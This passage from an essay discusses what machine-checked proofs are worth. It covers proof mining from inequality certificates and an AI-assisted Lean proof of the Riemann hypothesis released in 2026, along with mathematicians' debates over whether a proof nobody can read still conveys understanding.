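The newest four-color proof illustrates Kreisel's question well, though its developers planned the extra content from the start. The 1997 proof also gives a method for coloring a map with n regions in about n² steps. The 2026 proof uses 8,202 arrangements, thirteen times as many as the 1997 proof, chosen so that a program can remove many of them at once. Its method takes about n log n steps. For a million regions, the older method takes about a trillion steps and the newer one roughly 20 million. The proof with more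 cases therefore gives more information. It also revealed new structure in parts of maps that earlier proofs had not covered, but it has not brought anyone closer to a simple reason why four colors are enough.

Extracting procedures from proofs doesn't always separate a good proof from a bad one. "6 divides n³ − n" means that for every n there is an m with n³ − n = 6m. The case check yields a procedure with six branches, one for each remainder modulo 6. The factorization yields a single formula for m, the number of ways to choose three objects from n + 1. Both procedures give the same answer because only one m is possible for each n. The formula is better because we know what it counts, but its output doesn't include that information.

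Inequalities seem even less promising. Kreisel advised ignoring the parts of a proof that only establish "for all" statements with no "there is", because they contribute nothing to the bound. Most of what `nlinarith` proves is of this kind. For example, "2ab ≤ a² + b² for all a and b" contains no "there is", so there is nothing to extract.

A small change to the question makes the certificate useful again. Take the claim that ab + (a − b) ≤ 1 whenever a² + b² = 1, which `nlinarith` proves with the unhelpful hint (a − b)². Write N for ab + (a − b) − 1, as before. Since a² + b² = 1, one possible certificate comes down to

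N + N² + N(a − b)² + a²b² = 0

The two sides of the inequality are equal exactly when N = 0. The equation then reduces to a²b² = 0, so a or b must be zero. Since a² + b² = 1 and N = 0, the only solutions are (a, b) = (1, 0) and (0, −1).

The certificate also shows how quickly a and b must approach these points. Suppose that the left side of the inequality falls short of 1 by a small amount δ, so that N = −δ. Then

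a²b² = δ(1 + (a − b)² − δ)

and because (a − b)² is at most 2, a²b² is at most 3δ. If δ is 0.0003, for instance, ab lies between −0.03 and 0.03. This is the sort of result that proof mining produces, a rate where the original statement had none, and it comes from a certificate that explains very little.

It also leads to the explanation. Both solutions satisfy a − b = 1. If the inequality is an equality exactly when a − b = 1, a natural guess is that the difference between the two sides is a multiple of (a − b − 1)². Multiplying out confirms that it is half of this square, which is the short proof hidden in the hint. A person still has to recover the certificate, ask about equality and notice what the two solutions have in common.

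## What a checked but unreadable proof is worth

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and did not yet fully understand. He published about 17 million lines of Lean with a four-page note. A day later the organizations behind Lean and mathlib certified both the formal statement and the proof, in a declaration quoted in Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who helped check the proof, said in Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* that mathematicians knew it was correct but "we just don't know what the proof is".

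The hypothesis concerns how evenly the prime numbers are spread. There are 455,052,511 primes up to 10 billion, and the standard estimate is about 3,100 too high. If the hypothesis holds, the error never grows much faster than the square root of the number counted up to, and the square root of 10 billion is 100,000. Bernhard Riemann stated it in 1859 as the claim that his zeta function, apart from some well-understood exceptions, is zero only at complex numbers whose real part is ½. Alpöge's files also prove a generalized version, which similarly limits the error in counting, for example, the primes that end in 7.

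Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports compiling all 175,187 files of the proof, replaying each through Lean's kernel, and running a second, independently written kernel on the 1.48 million declarations that the main theorems depend on. These checks produced no errors, and the theorems use only Lean's three standard axioms.

### What a bare "yes" is good for

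Before Alpöge's announcement, interviewers asked mathematicians on film how people would feel if an AI produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Lean accepted but nobody could understand. HeadTopics' *AIによるリーマン予想証明の可能性と人間的理解のジレンマ* summarizes these interviews.

Leonardo de Moura said he would check that the formal statement was the right one and run several different kernels to see whether they agreed. If they did, he would call the result a major achievement even if nobody understood it at first, because researchers could then divide the proof up and study it piece by piece.

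Knowing only that a theorem is true is most useful to people who need the theorem and not the reason for it. Ken Ono, a mathematician at the University of Virginia and a founding member of Axiom Math, pointed out in the same interviews that hundreds or thousands of papers assume the Riemann hypothesis. Gary Miller's 1976 test for prime numbers is a well-known result that depends on the generalized version. To test an odd number n, write n − 1 as 2ˢd with d odd, pick a base a, and look at the remainders of aᵈ, a²ᵈ, a⁴ᵈ, …, aⁿ⁻¹ when divided by n. If n is prime, either the first remainder is 1 or one of the remainders before the last is n − 1.

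A composite number can pass the test for some bases. For n = 2047 = 23 · 89 and base 2, the exponent d is 1023. Since 2¹¹ = 2048 leaves remainder 1 and 1023 is a multiple of 11, 2¹⁰²³ also leaves remainder 1, so 2047 passes. It fails with base 3. The generalized hypothesis implies that every composite n fails for at least one base up to 2(ln n)², so for a 100-digit number it is enough to try about 106,000 bases. Until November, passing them all proved a number prime only if the hypothesis was true. That condition is now gone, and someone who runs the test doesn't need to know why the hypothesis holds. The practical gain is small, because other methods could already prove such numbers prime, but every other theorem that assumed no more than Alpöge proved has also become unconditional.

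The value of a checked proof also depends on how much people doubted the result beforehand. Almost nobody doubts the Riemann hypothesis. Daniel Litt, of the University of Toronto, said in the filmed interviews that a proof too complex for anyone to read would make him more confident of something he already believed but would hardly change his life as a mathematician. A checker's result matters more to someone about to spend six months building on a lemma that might be false, because even an unreadable proof or refutation could save most of the work.

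### Whether it is a proof for anyone

Jordan Ellenberg, of the University of Wisconsin–Madison, said in the interviews that 20 billion tokens of Lean that nobody could read would not be a proof of the Riemann hypothesis for him. Alex Kontorovich, of Rutgers University, said he does mathematics to understand, and he would respond to a huge machine proof by asking how the machine had done it. He thinks rigorous proof is needed because intuition can be wrong, but he sees a proof as a check on a person's understanding, not as the understanding itself.

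Under either position, such a theorem would be true. Both positions concern understanding, which is one of the two things a proof should provide, along with certainty, according to the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, a statement of mathematicians' shared values. For most of history nobody could check a proof without following it, so the two came together. Frank Calegari, a number theorist at the University of Chicago, wrote on his blog on 23 November that a proof and the understanding of it "are now clearly two quite different things". Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster than they can* reports this alongside the reaction of Brian Conrad of Stanford, who called it "frankly completely outrageous" to release a proof without fully understanding it. Calegari defended Alpöge with Litt's image of a library that holds every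 possible book. He argued that Alpöge had found the right volume and taken it off the shelf, and had not claimed to have written it in the usual sense.

Every mathematician relies on theorems whose proofs they have never read, but normally somebody has read those proofs and can answer questions. Ellenberg's "for him" may therefore be less strict than it seems. According to The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, Terence Tao of UCLA saw some comfort in this proof at least having a human author to consult. The comfort is limited, since Alpöge warned that his own summary of the parts Claude had worked out "might make zero sense".

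Eugenia Cheng made a harsher comparison in The Observer, quoted in The Week's *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*. Cheng argued that if the hypothesis is the Everest of mathematics, the AI proof is like flying to the summit in a helicopter, which is an achievement in helicopter technology and has nothing to do with mountaineering. The comparison would fit a machine that returned only the word "true", but a Lean file contains a complete proof that other people can study, shorten and use parts of in other work. Whether they can in practice depends on what is in the 17 million lines.

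### What fills 17 million lines

*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an illustrated guide with links into the Lean source, divides the argument into fourteen components and summarizes it in three steps. The first step concerns a weighted sum over the primes and their powers, minus its expected size. It shows that certain combinations of such sums stay below roughly √x throughout some very long ranges. Each range runs from Y to Y^(3/2), so one starting at ten thousand would end at a million, and there are such ranges with Y as large as one likes.

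The second step rules out zeros to the right of the line. If the zeta function had a zero with real part 0.7, the sum would swing up and down in proportion to x^0.7, and for large enough x it would break any bound close to √x. The last step rules out zeros to the left. Zeros off the line come in symmetric pairs, so a zero with real part 0.3 would require one with real part 0.7, which the second step excluded.

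Nearly all the difficulty is in the first step. It uses modern number theory, including chains of about √x theta lifts, which carry functions with many symmetries from one setting to another. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* describes one central idea as building objects that are highly divisible but limited in size. Among whole numbers, for example, the only multiple of 2²⁰ strictly between −1,000,000 and 1,000,000 is 0.

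The core of the proof is an estimate drawn from theory, so on this evidence the proof is not brute-force, even if heavy automation closes many of the individual goals. There seems to be no published count of how many lines are background theory, computation and case work, but there are some good clues about the split.

One possible reason for the files' length is that they build on mathlib alone, so they must include proofs of whatever it lacks. According to Not Boring's *Weekly Dose of Optimism #221*, Tao remarked that the proof appears to draw on the full power of modern work in arithmetic geometry and the Langlands program, a vast set of links between number theory and symmetry. The Indian Express reports that Claude had also needed 13 million lines to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem in September, although it was following a simplified version of a proof that people already understood.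 Files can therefore be enormous without containing any new or obscure idea.

The other clue is how much shorter the proof became when it was rewritten. Alpöge wrote on X that the original code was "full of garbage". On 25 November Luke Sernau, working with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a rewritten proof of the same five theorems in two editions, a compact one of about 76,000 lines and a reader's edition of about 300,000. (With comments and blank lines, the counts are 113,000 and 477,000, according to HeadTopics' *Riemann hypothesis*.) Rubinstein ran the compact edition through comparator, the tool that guards against malicious proofs, and all six of its kernels accepted it after five hours. The theorems again depend only on the three standard axioms, so the rewrite did not save space by assuming background theory without proof.

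Even the edition for readers is less than 2% of the original length, so most of the 17 million lines were model-generated detail that the theorem did not need. The rewriting did more than delete dead code, so some of the reduction must come from organizing the argument better. ProofOptimizer, which kept every lemma statement, shortened Seed-Prover's Olympiad proofs by only about half.

Another way to judge the length is the de Bruijn factor, which the blog Computational Complexity (2026) defines as the length of a formal proof divided by the length of the human one. No finished human version exists yet, but the mathematician Bartosz Naskręcki has prepared an exposition of 1,155 pages. At 40 lines a page, that is about 46,000 lines, which gives a factor of roughly 370 for Alpöge's files, between 6 and 7 for the readers' edition, and less than 2 for the compact one.

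### Badly explained, or too complex to explain

Litt said people might fail to understand a machine proof either because it was badly explained or because it was too complex to read in a lifetime. He expected many mathematicians to try to decipher a badly explained proof with help from AI. Adam Brown, of Google DeepMind, was more hopeful. He said language models had patiently explained things to him that he had not known, even in his own field, and he thought they might come to surpass people at both finding and interpreting proofs.

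When Alpöge released his files, nobody could say which kind of proof they contained. He wrote in his note that the version in ordinary language was more than 250,000 pages long, a widely repeated figure that suggested the worse kind. He later called that number a joke, according to HeadTopics' *AIが数学界屈指の難問「リーマン予想」を証明。人間はその解読に苦闘している*. In the same article, Abhishek Saha of Queen Mary University of London estimated that mathematicians working together could reduce the proof to a readable text of under 10,000 pages, and possibly under 1,000. The rewrite five days after the release makes the lower figure plausible.

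A thousand pages is still very long, perhaps partly because of the subject. According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, Alessandro Maria Masullo had been writing a proof of the Riemann hypothesis without AI, and the draft, announced hours after Alpöge's, runs to about 900 pages. It still has substantial gaps, so it is weak evidence, but it gives no reason to expect a short human proof.

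Readable accounts began to appear almost at once. Rubinstein posted 164 pages the day after the announcement and 265 the day after that, written with Claude and two other AI systems. This guide explains how the hypothesis follows from the main inequality, which is the hard estimate described above. It reduces that inequality to thirteen numbered hypotheses in classical terms but does not prove it, and it identifies what it takes from the Lean files. Two other expositions are much longer, Naskręcki's and another of 1,687 pages. AI wrote much of both, and according to Root.cz, neither has had a full independent human review.

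That last point is a problem for Brown's position. A kernel checks the Lean code, but nothing checks the explanation in the same way, and a fluent explanation can describe an argument that the code does not contain. This may already have happened with OpenAI's September result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. OpenAI published both a paper and a Lean proof, and a preprint reported by The Indian Express argues that the two do not correspond. If the preprint is right, readers of the paper are studying an argument that no kernel has checked.

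The illustrated guide to Alpöge's proof deals with this problem better than most. It links each step to a place in the source, and Lean has also checked the closing steps separately, with the hard estimate as an explicit hypothesis. A reader can therefore fully understand how the theorem follows from the estimate, and be sure that it does, without reading anything about theta lifts.

Other people can apparently use the method already. On 29 November, nine days after the original proof, Axiom Math announced an extension to the zeta functions of certain larger number systems. An independent check the next day confirmed that the formal proof compiles with three declared assumptions, each standing for a published theorem, but people still have to confirm that the assumptions match those theorems. The speed of the extension suggests that mathematicians learned something from the original proof,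 though it's hard to tell how much human understanding went into the extension.

### Tao's case against solving problems faster

Tao's objection applies to readable proofs as well as unreadable ones. In a lecture at Caltech on 9 October 2026, six weeks before Alpöge's announcement, he argued that "blind optimization of problem-solving alone" now actively harms the long-term health of mathematics. He compared open problems to lighthouses, which help people explore the landscape and are not destinations in themselves. What mathematicians learn from failed attempts and partial progress can be worth more than the final solution, so a machine that reaches the solution too early may prevent the more valuable work.

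Mathematicians had 167 years to develop ideas around the Riemann hypothesis, and the proof appears to use many of them, so it is not the best example of the harm. Tao had told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in March that people prize the problem because solving it should require either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. The proof seems to have made such a connection, since Root.cz describes a surprising link between the primes, elliptic curves and theta functions. James Maynard of Oxford thought it too early to say how much of the proof was new theory and how much used existing techniques.

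Tao's argument is stronger for younger problems. On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of results. *New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026) reports that the model tried about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt, and used an average of three hours' worth of compute per solution. Vamsi Pritham Pingali, a mathematician at the Indian Institute of Science, told The Indian Express that the model had "solved entire research programmes" before young researchers had time to adapt. If those programmes would have produced new methods, mathematicians now need another reason to develop those methods. Nobody can measure that loss, but it doesn't depend on whether the solutions are correct or well written.

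### Papers from the same machines

OpenAI's manuscripts also help us judge whether machine proofs have to be opaque, because they are written in ordinary mathematical language. By mid-October, 300 of the remaining 719 (about 42%) also had Lean proofs. None of the three that OpenAI had withdrawn had one. A sign error had invalidated the argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. For most of these papers, then, the problem was the reverse of Alpöge's, because people could read the argument but had no mechanical guarantee that it was right.

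The best-known of the papers, at 199 pages, proves the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker statement that excludes zeros from a strip of fixed width. Researchers complained about the quality of the AI's explanations, but within weeks Jonathan Keating of Oxford could say that the proof combined many ideas people had toyed with but never put together. He could say only that the ingredients of Alpöge's proof looked completely different at first glance.

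On the day of the Riemann proof, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University also posted a 79-page paper on the Navier–Stokes equations, which offers a still clearer contrast. This result was also found with the help of AI. Its theorem is that a fluid that starts out calm can, according to the equations, reach infinite speed with nothing pushing it from outside. Specialists could start reading the argument at once, though they could not yet check all of it. Hindustan Times reports that the proof depends on a numerical certificate that the two had not yet released.

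Comparing the two arguments by length, 79 pages against 17 million lines, is unfair. A paper can cite earlier results and leave routine steps to the reader, while Alpöge's files prove everything not already in mathlib. The problems also differ in kind, since a single flow that reaches infinite speed is enough to answer one, while the other makes a claim about infinitely many zeros. But Alpöge worked on both arguments and released them on the same day. Much of the difference for a reader came from the choice to release a paper for specialists in one case and a first draft of code that nobody had cleaned up in the other.
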